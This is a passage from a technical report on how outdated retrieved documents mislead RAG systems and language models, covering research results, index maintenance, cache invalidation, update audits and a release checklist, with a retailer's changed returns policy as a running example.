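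Without documents, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in each subject correctly, but one outdated line overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine (89%), 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues do not state which instruction GPT-5.5 received, but they report its results directly after those for models told to follow the document, so it probably had the same instruction. If so, the 89% should be compared with the 66% and 75%, and does not show what GPT-5.5 would do with an ordinary prompt.

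It is also debatable whether a model has failed when it obeys an instruction to prefer the document. The 30% and 37% figures are better evidence of a weakness, because the models had no instruction to change their answers.

When the researchers replaced the outdated line with the current one and kept the instruction to follow it, six open models answered correctly in 520 of 522 medical trials. They corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier errors and kept all their correct answers. So these models readily use a document but are much worse at judging whether it still applies.

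### Dates and end dates

A model might do better if it knew the dates of both the document and the question. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 reversals with a confirmed end date. They varied only the date of the question, so that each old document was valid on one date and expired on the other. Two other versions of the prompt also stated when the old rule stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

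The table gives the applicability gaps, the drop in old answers (in points) once a rule has expired.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Qwen-72B switched from the old answer to the current one in 6 of the 50 cases with dates alone and in all 50 with the end date.

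The poor results with dates alone are partly due to the prompt, because two dates do not establish whether a rule is still in force unless the model already knows about the reversal. The perfect results probably overstate how well the large models would do in practice. They chose between two answers, so a model that saw the old rule had ended could pick the other by elimination. A customer's question does not include options, so a model that knows only that the 30-day limit has ended still has to find the 60-day limit somewhere.

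If a passage is recorded as expired, the system can usually keep it from the reader. Stating the end date is therefore most useful when the old text has to stay, as it does for the customer who bought a coat in January. It can't help if nobody recorded when a rule expired.

Asking the model whether a document looks outdated is of limited use. In a separate test, Llama 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents "superseded", but also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the document, it still lost 35 of 53 correct answers. Qwen 7B labelled most of the outdated documents "uncertain" and lost 36 of 49 correct answers. The models gave their labels and answers in separate conversations, so a label in the same prompt might have more effect. Operators who use such a check should have software act on the result, for example by withholding the passage.

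Telling a model when a document was collected can cause errors. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave five open models an older and a newer revision of the same Wikipedia page, each with its true revision time and a supposed collection date. One collection date matched the date of the question, and the other was the following day. The newer revision was always the right one to use, but when the researchers swapped only the collection dates so that the older revision carried the question's date, accuracy fell by 38 to 51 points. Qwen2.5-72B dropped from 77% to 28%.

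Telling the models not to choose by collection date barely changed the losses. Swapping the dates made little difference when both were months after the question.

Newer models did much better. On 128 of these pages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points, and none of their losses was clearly different from zero. Reasoning may account for part of the improvement, because letting Qwen3.5-35B think before answering cut its loss from 30 points to 11. Operators who run smaller open models should still keep crawl and upload dates out of the prompt, though their software can use the dates for maintenance.

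### Swapping states inside the model

Ahmed and colleagues also used a method called activation patching to look for where in the model the date of the question affects the answer. A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer every position in the prompt has an internal state, which is a long list of numbers.

1. Take two prompts that are identical except for the date of the question. On one date the old rule applies, and on the other it has ended.
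2. Run both prompts and record the internal states at that date.
3. Run the prompt with the later date again, but insert the states recorded from the earlier date.
4. Measure how far the model's preference moves towards the old answer.

The preference moved by 23.08 logits in Qwen-72B and 7.82 in Llama-70B. A logit is the raw score a model gives an option before converting scores into probabilities. A shift of 7.82 logits multiplies the odds of the old answer by about 2,500. The same swap at the document's own date, which was identical in both prompts, moved the preference by only 0.04 and 0.03 logits, respectively.

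This result mainly confirms that the method works. The researchers made the swap at the first layer, where the two prompts differ in little except the date itself, so inserting the other prompt's states is almost the same as typing the other date. Changing the date in the text moved the preference by nearly the same amounts as the swap did (23.07 and 7.78).

At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the effect reached 75% of its full size by layer 39 of 80 in Llama-70B and 80% by layer 63 of 80 in Qwen-72B. Attention heads made the first clear contribution. The same heads were active when the models compared ordinary dates or checked whether a number exceeded a threshold. The models therefore seem to decide whether a rule still applies by using a general ability to compare things, rather than a separate mechanism.

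The experiment covers at most 20 cases per model, all with explicit answer options and all chosen because the model already switched answers correctly. It can't explain the cases in which a model ignores the date, and its results may not apply when a model writes a free answer. It hasn't produced a repair either. When the researchers pushed Qwen's internal states towards the current answer, they corrected at most 2 of 14 poisoned medical answers and 1 of 14 legal ones, no better than random pushes of the same size.

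### When old and new passages arrive together

In the poisoning tests, the model saw only the outdated text. An index with several versions will often return both the outdated and the current text, which gives the model a chance to choose correctly. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on their questions about Wikipedia changes. Their prompt included the dates, asked for an up-to-date answer and allowed the reply "Unsure". The scores are the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

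| Passages given to the reader | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, with one distractor | 89.1 | 85.7 | 76.3 | 89.5 |
| Current, with six distractors | 88.0 | 80.9 | 70.2 | 88.0 |
| Current and outdated, most relevant first | 73.0 | 50.9 | 33.9 | 65.5 |
| Current and outdated, newest first | 83.9 | 55.6 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| Current and outdated, oldest first | 61.0 | 44.6 | 61.5 | 71.4 |
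| Outdated, with one distractor | −71.2 | −68.8 | −63.0 | – |
| No documents | −19.2 | −11.0 | −1.5 | – |

One outdated passage did far more harm than six distractors. Increasing the number of distractors from one to six lowered these readers' scores by 1 to 6 points. When the passages were in order of relevance, scores with a single outdated passage were 16 to 42 points lower than with one distractor. An outdated passage contains a complete, plausible answer in nearly the same words as the right one, while a distractor contains no answer.

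Even when both passages had dates, their order greatly affected scores, and the better order differed between models. Llama 70B scored 84 with the newest passage first and 61 with the oldest first. Qwen 7B scored 8 with the newest first and 62 with the oldest first, and its share of wrong answers fell from 34% to 9% when the current passage came last. GPT-4o, which Ouyang and colleagues tested on 1,000 questions instead of 10,000, also did better with the current passage last. An operator who sorts passages by date based on one model's results could therefore make another model perform much worse.

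All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to order. An operator can test this by running the same questions twice, with the order of the passages reversed in the second run. The operator should repeat the test after replacing the reader model, because the better order may change.

Outdated text alone was worse than no text. Without documents, Llama 70B answered 9% of the questions correctly and 29% incorrectly, and declined the rest. With an outdated passage and a distractor, it was wrong 83% of the time. Qwen's rate of wrong answers rose from 2% to 71%. These models knew few of the answers, so the passage had few correct answers to overturn. The harm came from the models giving confident wrong answers where they would otherwise have answered "Unsure", which the poisoning rate doesn't count.

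A system that searches the web can give an outdated answer even when it has found the right page. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, found that models often answer from search-result snippets without opening the pages, and that this goes with more outdated answers and less faithful citations. Even when retrieved evidence influenced a model's internal predictions, the final answer could still favour the old value. It is therefore worth recording whether an agent opened the page it cites.

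### How much outdated text is too much

Retrieval corrects some answers and spoils others, so there must be a share of outdated text at which it stops being worthwhile. None of these studies calculates that share. The simple model here does so using figures from Ahmed and colleagues. It needs four quantities:

- a is the reader's accuracy without documents.
- u is its accuracy when it receives current text.
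- P is the poisoning rate.
- q is the share of questions for which the reader receives outdated text.

For the other questions, a share 1 − q, the reader receives current text. With outdated text, it keeps a share 1 − P of the answers it already had right, and the model assumes that it gets everything else wrong. Accuracy with retrieval is then

(1 − q) × u + q × a × (1 − P)

This is higher than a as long as

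q < (u − a) / (u − a × (1 − P))

If u is 98%, the prompt is neutral (P = 37%), and the reader is right 80% of the time without documents, the limit is 0.18 / (0.98 − 0.80 × 0.63), or 38%. The table gives the limit for other cases.

| Accuracy without documents | Neutral prompt, P = 37% | Told to follow the document, P = 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 56% |
| 80% | 38% | 23% |
| 95% | 8% | 4% |

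Upgrading the model can turn a helpful index into a harmful one, even if the documents stay the same. If a fifth of the retrieved text is outdated and the prompt is neutral, retrieval raises the accuracy of a model that already knows 80% of the answers to 88%, but lowers the accuracy of one that knows 95% to 90%. A weak model benefits from retrieval even when half the text in the index is outdated, while a model that knows 95% of the answers can tolerate very little outdated text.

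The least certain figure is u, which comes from medical trials that instructed the models to follow the document, whereas the 37% comes from trials without that instruction. If a neutral prompt lowered u to 90%, the limit for the 80% reader would fall from 38% to 25%, and the 95% reader would never gain from retrieval. The calculation also ignores failed searches and mixtures of old and new passages, and it treats a wrong answer as no worse than an abstention. For a handling fee that appears only in the retailer's own terms, a is close to zero, so the limit is close to 100%. But Ouyang and colleagues' results show that outdated text about such a fee would replace a harmless "Unsure" with a wrong figure.

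The retailer can measure a, u and P with its own test questions. To estimate q, it can take a few hundred real questions and have someone check whether the passages that reached the reader were still in force.

### Choosing the instruction

The same approach shows when an instruction to follow the document pays. Let g be the increase in u that the instruction brings, and let d be the increase in P. The instruction improves accuracy while

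q < g / (g + a × d)

With a = 80% and d = 38 points, as for Qwen 7B in medicine, an instruction that raises the use of current text by 5 points is worthwhile as long as less than 14% of the retrieved text is outdated. If it adds only 1 point, the limit is about 3%. The gain may well be small, because most of the models in Jeripity Venkata's test nearly always followed a lone statement without any such instruction. A retailer that refreshes its index every night might still benefit, but one with an unsorted archive probably wouldn't.

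In *FutureBench*, telling models to trust their own knowledge over a passage seems to have little effect on accuracy when the passage is true. The test used invented false passages, not outdated ones. For questions about events before the models' cutoffs, the basic prompt asked each model to give the answer it believed when the passage and its knowledge disagreed. GPT-5.1 still adopted the false answer for 43% of these questions, and three of the other four models did so for about 80%. A second prompt, which warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and gave the model's knowledge priority, lowered the rate in all five models and changed accuracy with true passages by less than a point.

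But the test of the warning was not designed to include many questions where the model firmly remembers an old value and the passage gives a new one, which is the case people install RAG for. On the older events, when a model knew the answer, the true passage agreed with it, so trusting its memory did no harm. On events after the cutoff, the models usually had no answer of their own. When a model does remember an outdated policy, a prompt that calls a contradicting passage "likely wrong" would leave the customer with the old answer of 30 days. The warning is better suited to settled facts, or to sources that an attacker could edit, than to a policy that changes.

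Both kinds of instruction favor one source before anyone knows which is out of date. It is better to make trust depend on time. Hu and colleagues' prompt states the year for which the answer should hold, asks for the latest value that still applies then, and tells the model to ignore values that a later relevant document has replaced. The retailer could write: "Today is 5 December 2026. Use a policy only if it applies to the customer's purchase date. If the passages don't show which policy applies, say so." This works only if the passages include each policy's start and end dates. Reordering the retrieved passages by date before the model reads them can also help a little.

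Stronger wording does not reliably substitute for that information. Sun and colleagues tested weak, neutral and strict versions of their instructions on two small models. Changing "based only on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" raised Mistral 7B's average score from 46 to 49 but lowered OLMo2 7B's from 45 to 31.

### Showing both values, or neither

When the system has identified which value is current, it should give that value first. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), a study of disagreeing sources in search results, recommends this for conflicts caused by outdated information and treats mentioning the older sources as optional. In one of its examples, sources put the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage at 35, 37 or 38, depending on when they appeared. Listing all three would only confuse the reader. For the returns question, "60 days" is enough for someone who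 bought an item last week.

The answer should include the old value when it may still apply to the person asking. If the retailer doesn't know when the customer bought the coat, the system should ask, or resolve the conflict between the two policies by replying that the limit is 60 days for purchases from 1 March 2026 and 30 days for earlier ones.

Sometimes the retrieved passages disagree and nothing shows which is newer. If two values are equally plausible, the system has at best an even chance of choosing the correct one. That chance is too low to justify giving a single answer if a wrong answer would do more harm than a correct one would do good. In that case, the system should show both values with their sources or pass the question to someone who can check.

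Models don't reliably report both answers on their own when retrieved passages conflict. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 two contradictory passages and asked it to select every answer they supported. It scored 59.7 on F1, which penalises missed answers as well as wrong ones. If F1 is calculated for each question and then averaged, always choosing one of the two right answers would score about 67. It is safer to have the model extract the value from each passage separately and let software compare the values. If they differ, the software can insert both into a prewritten sentence.

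Prompting a model to abstain can also reduce correct answers. *FutureBench* includes a prompt instructing the model to check the passage and abstain if it seems unreliable. On events after its cutoff, Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted false answers 10.7 percentage points less often with this prompt, nearly always because it abstained. But when the passage was true, it also answered correctly 15.6 points less often. If one passage in ten were false, a wrong answer would have to be about 13 times as harmful as a missed right one for the prompt to be worthwhile. That may be true for drug doses, but it is unlikely for opening hours. A general instruction to be suspicious is therefore a poor default. A better trigger for abstaining is a specific problem, such as two values without dates or a policy whose end date has passed.

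The hardest case has no such trigger. The model receives one passage that looks valid but is older than what it learned in training. The only sign of the conflict is that the model would answer differently without documents. A system can generate that answer in a separate call and compare it with the passage. If they agree, the system can reply at once. If they differ and the policy in the passage took effect after the model's training cutoff, the passage is almost certainly the newer source. If the policy is older than the cutoff, the training data may include a later change, and the system should check the live official page before replying.

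None of these studies tested that rule, and it will raise false alarms. A model with a cutoff of June 2026 may still answer "30 days" from memory, so the system would flag a correct 60-day policy, leading to one unnecessary look at the official page. The same check would catch the old 30-day policy when the model's answer from memory is 60 days, before the customer sees the wrong limit.

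## Putting an update into service and checking its effects

When an employee changes the time limit on a retailer's returns page from 30 days to 60, the RAG system still holds copies of the old text. These copies may be in the index, in model-written summaries of the page, and in stored answers to common questions. Software has to replace or remove every copy. The operator then has to check that the answer about returns has changed and that unrelated answers haven't.

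### From the edited page to the index

Each step can fail in its own way, and the symptoms help an operator work out which one did.

| Step | Possible failure | What customers see | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the edit | The software never fetches the new page | "30 days" every time, with a link to a page that gives 60 | Compare the stored text with the live page |
| Cut the text into passages | A new boundary separates the limit from its start date | "60 days" for a coat bought in January | Read the new passages |
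| Embed and insert the passages | The job stops halfway | "I don't know", or an answer from the model's memory | Search for a sentence from the new page |
| Delete the old passages | Some of them remain | "30 days" for some wordings of the question and "60 days" for others | Search the index for the exact text "30 days" |
| Rebuild summaries | An old summary remains | "60 days" for a narrow question, but "30 days" for "How do returns work?" | Compare the summary's date with the last edit |
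| Clear stored answers | An old answer remains | An instant "30 days" for common wordings and a slower "60 days" for unusual ones | Ask again with stored answers switched off |

Software can detect edits by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a text. Changing a single character produces a different hash. *LiveVectorLake* (2026) describes a system that hashes every paragraph and compares the hashes with those from the previous version. The system sends only new and modified paragraphs to the embedding model and identifies which ones have been removed.

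The retailer's publishing system can announce each edit, but software has to revisit other companies' pages to discover changes. A program could avoid downloading an unchanged page again by asking the web server whether it has changed since the last visit. In *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) report a live test in which only 11.3% of servers returned the reply that means "not modified". They also gave 396 changes detected by hashes to a small language model, which classified 34.3% as affecting the answer to the question. Many of the others were probably cosmetic, such as a rotating banner or a view counter.

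A small edit can alter many passages if the software cuts text into pieces of fixed length, because a sentence added near the top moves every later boundary. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 120 pairs of successive Wikipedia versions. In one English article, an edit affected 0.13% of the text, but 49% of the article needed new embeddings with fixed-length cutting, compared with 8% when the text was cut at paragraph breaks. On average, fixed-length cutting required new embeddings for 57% of an English article and 68% of a Chinese one, while paragraph-based cutting required them for 38% and 56%. Both methods found the evidence for about 97% to 98% of the test questions, so cutting at paragraphs saved work with no clear loss in retrieval.

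Shifting passage boundaries can also leave old text in the index. Suppose the software numbers each document's passages and overwrites them in order. If the old version of a policy had 12 passages and the new one has 10, passages 11 and 12 of the old version stay in the index. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends deleting every passage that carries the document's identifier before inserting the new ones. The software can still recognise unchanged passages by their hashes and reuse their embeddings.

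Deleting the old returns policy before inserting the new one briefly leaves the index with no policy, while inserting first leaves it with two for a period. An alternative is to give each passage a field that marks whether it is the latest version, and to restrict every search to the latest passages. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) uses this method to keep old versions without retrieving them. If the system also has a keyword index, the restriction must apply there too.

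Delete commands seem dependable. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) tested them on five vector databases and search libraries. They ran a query that ranked a chosen record first, deleted the record by its identifier, and repeated the query. The record was absent from the top 40 results in all 270 trials. The collections were small, and the researchers waited two to five seconds before searching the cloud databases again, because changes there take time to spread. The greater risk is that the software never sends a delete command for some passages.

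### Removing vectors from a large index

Large vector indexes don't compare a question with every passage. A widely used method called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) links each vector to some of its neighbours, and a search follows these links towards the question's vector. This is fast, but a search can only find vectors that the links lead to. Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025), in *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, compared three ways of deleting vectors from such an index:

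- Logical deletion flags the vector and drops it from the results, but leaves it in the index. It was the fastest method, but search accuracy kept falling as the researchers repeated the updates.
- Physical deletion removes the vector and its links. Accuracy fell at first and then levelled off.
- Rebuilding constructs all the links again from the remaining vectors. It gave the best accuracy but took the most computation.

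Logical deletion can also produce empty results. In the version that Yamashita and colleagues describe, the search first finds the nearest vectors and then discards the flagged ones. If the five nearest passages are all old copies of the returns policy, the reader receives no passages. A customer would see "I don't know", even though the new policy is in the index.

They suggest combining logical deletion with occasional rebuilding. If accuracy starts at R₀, falls by d with each batch of updates, and must stay above a target α, the operator can wait about (R₀ − α) / d batches before rebuilding. With a starting accuracy of 95%, a loss of one point per batch and a target of 90%, the wait is about five batches. In one of their tests, each batch replaced a fifth of the index and the target was 84%, so they had to rebuild after every batch.

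Reusing the space of deleted vectors can also make other vectors unreachable. When HNSW puts a new vector in the place of a deleted one, it rearranges the links nearby, and some neighbours can lose every link that leads to them. In *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) repeatedly deleted and reinserted 5% of an index. After about 3,000 rounds, searches could no longer reach 3% to 4% of the vectors and recall had fallen by about 3%, and making the search more thorough didn't help.

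Those rounds replaced the equivalent of the whole index 150 times, so a retailer that edits a few pages a week is unlikely to see this problem. Newer methods, such as the one in *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025), are designed to preserve recall after deletions. An operator can test for unreachable passages by searching for each one with its own vector. If the index holds only a few thousand passages, the operator can avoid the problem by comparing the question with every vector.

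### Summaries and stored answers

Some RAG systems use a model to summarise groups of passages, then summarise the summaries, so that they can answer broad questions. *EraRAG* (2025) explains that when a passage changes, every summary built on it, directly or through other summaries, becomes outdated. *post-graph-rag* (2026) deletes its old summaries before writing new ones, and warns when the oldest summary predates the latest change to the stored facts. When someone deletes a document, the system in *Lightfoot* (2026) also removes the facts a model extracted from it and invalidates the topic summaries that covered it.

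In Yadav's test on changed program logic, a reader scored 97.5% with the current source and 0% with only an outdated summary. With the summary, 47.5% of its answers gave the old value and the rest were wrong in other ways. The 40 cases cover a narrow range of changes, since half changed a threshold and half changed an arithmetic operator. Because Yadav supplied each text directly, the test doesn't measure how often software would detect that a summary was out of date.

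Retrieving a correction while leaving the outdated material in place is a poor substitute for rebuilding that material. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* tested this with material that went out of date after the system had prepared it. The search ranked the right correction first at every number of updates tested. Even so, on questions that required two linked facts, accuracy was at least 64 points lower than with the full context, although the model's limited reasoning ability may explain part of that gap.

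Stored answers are riskier because the system may return them without consulting any document. A semantic cache reuses an earlier answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. In *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Shah (2026) changed numbers in the documents after the system had stored its answers. A plain semantic cache then gave a wrong stored answer to 35% of all questions in one dataset and 51.5% in another. The edits didn't cause all of these errors, since the cache in the first dataset was still wrong for 15.5% of questions when customers repeated a question about unchanged documents.

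Shah reduced the rates to 0% and 1.5% by searching again for each question and reusing an answer only if it passed four checks:

1. The new question is similar to the old one.
2. The two searches found mostly the same passages.
3. Those passages have the same version numbers as before.
4. At least 60% of the important words in the stored answer appear in the new passages.

But the system was then safe mainly because it almost never reused stored answers. It used them for only 0.5% and 2% of the questions in these tests, and its typical response was 4% to 7% slower than without an answer cache.

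Shah found that the word check prevented nearly all the errors, but it wouldn't protect the retailer, because its formula ignores words of fewer than three characters and would miss a change from "30" to "60". Even if the formula counted the numbers, most of the other words in "You have 30 days to return an item" would still match. The version check would catch the change. A simpler design is to record which document versions each answer came from and delete the answer as soon as one of those documents changes.

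For pages that belong to someone else, the operator has to estimate how long an answer will last. Mansoor and colleagues revisited web pages over a week and estimated that half the pages behind questions about company and policy facts would change within 16 days. They assume that stored answers go out of date 1.5 times as fast as pages, which gives

chance that an answer is outdated after t days = 1 − 2^(−1.5t / 16)

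Keeping this chance below 10% means discarding such an answer after about 39 hours. This limit is cautious because only about a third of the detected changes affected an answer. The retailer knows exactly when its own policies change, so it doesn't need an estimate for them.

### Replacing the embedding model

Replacing or retraining the embedding model means embedding every document again. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) warns that this applies even to a new version of the same model. If an upgrade reaches only the software that embeds questions, the system will still return passages, but they may have little to do with the question.

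The standard method is to build a second index, test it, switch traffic to it and then retire the old one. This is cheap for most organisations. At the prices quoted in that paper, embedding a million passages of 200 tokens each would cost $4 with OpenAI's smaller model and $26 with its larger one. Embedding billions of documents can take days on powerful hardware.

*Drift-Adapter* (2025) proposes a way to keep the old index when the embedding model changes. The system embeds a sample of documents with both the old and new models and learns a function that converts new vectors into approximate old ones. It then embeds each question with the new model, converts the resulting vector and searches the old index.

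Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, argue that researchers have compared such adapters with the wrong baseline. An adapter that reaches most of the new model's recall may still be worse than not upgrading. In one typical upgrade, recall in the top ten results rose from 83.4% with the old model to 88.1% with the new one. An adapter therefore had to reach 94.7% of the new model's recall to equal the old model, and the best of five types reached 64%. Adapters beat the old model only when both models were large and came from the same family, and the margin was negligible.

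They also tested a gradual method, in which the old index supplies candidates and the new model embeds and reorders them. In the same upgrade, recall came within 0.23 percentage points of the new model's after the new model had embedded 26.4% of the collection. But the gradual method only changes when the work happens, because every method must embed every document before the operator can retire the old index.

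While a new index is being built, edits must go into both it and the current one. Otherwise, the retailer could publish the 60-day limit on Monday, switch on Tuesday to an index built from Sunday's files, and start telling customers "30 days" again.

### Detecting unintended changes

An update can also alter answers that should have stayed the same. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) tested this in *When Knowledge Changes*. They started with questions that the system had answered correctly in all ten trials with documents, and never without them. They then changed the documents or search settings, one change at a time, and checked whether the answer changed when, and only when, it should. The table gives the range of failure rates across five datasets.

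| Change | Wrong responses to the change (%) |
|---|---|
| Switch to a larger embedding model | 0.0–13.6 |
| Merge neighbouring passages | 2.3–8.1 |
| Split passages in two | 5.0–14.7 |
| Shift the passage boundaries | 7.3–11.0 |
| Give the reader three passages instead of one | 2.1–9.3 |
| Add a passage that contradicts the answer | 11.5–27.6 |

The system normally gave its reader only one passage, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for a system that supplies five. They still show that technical maintenance can change answers even when nobody has edited a fact.

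Kim and colleagues report that their before-and-after comparison detected faults far better than RAGAS, a popular set of automatic scores for RAG answers. Their method had F1 scores between 0.93 and 1.00, compared with 0.57 for the best RAGAS measure. The test favoured their method because every original answer was known to be correct. However, RAGAS measures such as faithfulness have a weakness here, because an answer of "30 days" is faithful to an outdated passage that says 30 days.

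Comparing one answer before an update with one answer after it can mislead, because language models often vary their answers anyway. The Snapshot Compatibility Audit, introduced in August 2026 in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, corrects for this variation in four steps:

1. Choose the questions without looking at the results, and fix the model, prompt and search settings for both versions of the index.
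2. Ask every question at least twice on each version. Keep every valid reply, including "unknown". If the model runs on a shared service, vary the order of the runs so that a change in the service doesn't affect only one version.
3. Have a judge decide which answers mean the same thing, without knowing which version produced them or which is correct.
4. Calculate the excess answer churn, then read the answers that changed and decide whether to release the update.

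Let the two answers from the old index be L₁ and L₂, and those from the new index H₁ and H₂. The agreement between two answers, k, is 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 if they don't. For each question,

agreement within versions: w = [k(L₁, L₂) + k(H₁, H₂)] / 2

agreement between versions: c = [k(L₁, H₁) + k(L₁, H₂) + k(L₂, H₁) + k(L₂, H₂)] / 4

The excess answer churn is the average of w − c over all the questions. Here is the formula applied to some possible answers to the returns question.

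| Old index | New index | w | c | w − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30 | 60, 60 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 30, 30 | 30, 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 30, 60 | 30, 60 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A single unusual answer doesn't count as a change. Individual questions can have negative values, but these balance out on average. If a reader picked 30 or 60 at random on both versions, its expected churn would be zero.

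The main test used 400 questions that people had typed into Google. The old index contained one of the seven parts of a web collection, and the new index contained all seven. The reader, DeepSeek V4 Flash, received eight documents per question. Its answers disagreed in 21.1% of comparisons between versions and in 10.9% of comparisons between repeated runs. The difference, or excess churn, was 10.25 points when calculated from the unrounded rates (95% interval 7.2 to 13.4).

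Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points across 800 comparisons. In 46 of them, the answer stopped matching the answer key, and in 34 it started matching, for a net loss of 12. In another 155, the answer changed in meaning but didn't match the key before or after, so the change didn't affect accuracy.

Nearly all the excess churn came from 40 questions on which the two runs of each version agreed with each other but the two versions gave different answers. When asked for Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the system answered "Devastator" both times with the smaller index and "Executor" both times with the larger one. Some changes were improvements. When the system was asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*, both answers changed from "unknown" to "Polly Walker".

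The accuracy measure was unusually strict because it required the whole answer to match the key, so a longer answer that contained the right name could fail. Only about 16% of answers passed. A more lenient grader would probably have detected more of the changes. But the churn result doesn't depend on the answer key, and a judge from another company agreed with 95.7% of the original judgments in a sample of 50 questions.

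The test also doesn't measure what happens when a fact changes, because the collection grew but nobody revised the documents in it. The researchers used one search service and one family of models. Churn was similar, at 8.75 points, when a second DeepSeek model answered 100 of the questions, but it was only 2.1 points on a separate set of 200 trivia questions. An operator therefore can't assume that a typical update will change a tenth of the answers.

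Excess churn also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. After the returns policy changes, a churn of zero on the returns question would mean the update had failed. The operator therefore needs separate questions for facts that changed and facts that didn't.

### A release checklist

For a routine edit, steps 1 to 4 and step 7 are enough. The full list is for large imports, new embedding models and changes to how the software splits text.

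1. List every changed or withdrawn document. For each one, confirm that the number of current passages in the index matches the number the new version should have.
2. Search all the indexes, summaries and stored answers for the old value as exact text. Check each match, since "30 days" may also be the correct period for something else.
3. Ask the changed-answer questions several times in different wordings. Include a question about the past, such as the coat bought in January, and a question about each withdrawn rule. Any outdated answer should stop the release.
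4. If a changed-answer question fails, give the reader the new passage by hand. If it then answers correctly, the fault lies in the index, the search or a stored answer. If it still answers "30 days", the reader is relying on its memory.
5. Ask the unchanged questions twice on the old index and twice on the new one, and calculate the excess answer churn. With 400 questions, the interval will be roughly 3 points either way, and with 100 it will be about 5.
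6. Read every unchanged question whose answer flipped consistently. Stop the release if any of these flips would harm a customer, even if accuracy has risen overall.
7. After switching to the new version, repeat the changed-answer questions through the public website with stored answers enabled. Tests that bypass the cache can't reveal an old answer in it.
8. Keep the old index for a while in case something goes wrong, but remember that restoring it also restores the 30-day limit. Apply urgent corrections to both versions.

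The operator should set the limit for excess churn before seeing the results. A retailer might accept 3 points on questions about product descriptions but want to read every changed answer about refunds.

### Outdated answers in deployed assistants

Public AI assistants that search the web face the same problems on a much larger scale. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC audited four of them for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

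The EBU describes outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems. But the journalists rated accuracy as a whole, so the 20% doesn't measure how many answers were outdated. The assistants have also changed a great deal since then. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o at the time, and in the BBC's own results, significant accuracy problems had already fallen from 31% to 25% of answers over the previous six months.

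In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. Its answer to a question about bird flu claimed that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

Some of these failures came from retrieval, and others from how the model used what it retrieved. The 2006 article was the wrong document to retrieve, but Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a future possibility while citing a White House page that had the correct information. The Finnish broadcaster Yle also found that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account.

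The assistants had the most trouble with questions about changing facts. Leaving aside problems with sources, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

Users could have caught some of these errors without knowing the right answer. Copilot's reply about the pope contradicted itself, the date on the bird flu article was a clear warning, and one of ChatGPT's sources for the pope was an unrelated Wikipedia page about Yle. But a fluent answer with no date or link gives users nothing to check. Assistants can help by showing the date of each source and the date from which a rule or fact applies.

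Operators could have noticed more outdated answers, because the death of a pope, an election and a change of chancellor are public events that each make a known set of answers wrong. An operator can prepare questions about these facts and put them to the assistant as soon as the event occurs, in every language it supports.

The retailer can calculate the rate of outdated answers, which the EBU's audit couldn't provide, because it knows exactly what changed and when. It can search its records for every answer containing "30 days" that the system gave after 1 March 2026, and have someone exclude those that correctly concerned earlier purchases or other rules. The remaining answers are outdated, and the rate is their number divided by the number of returns questions in the same period. The records may also show which customers need a correction.
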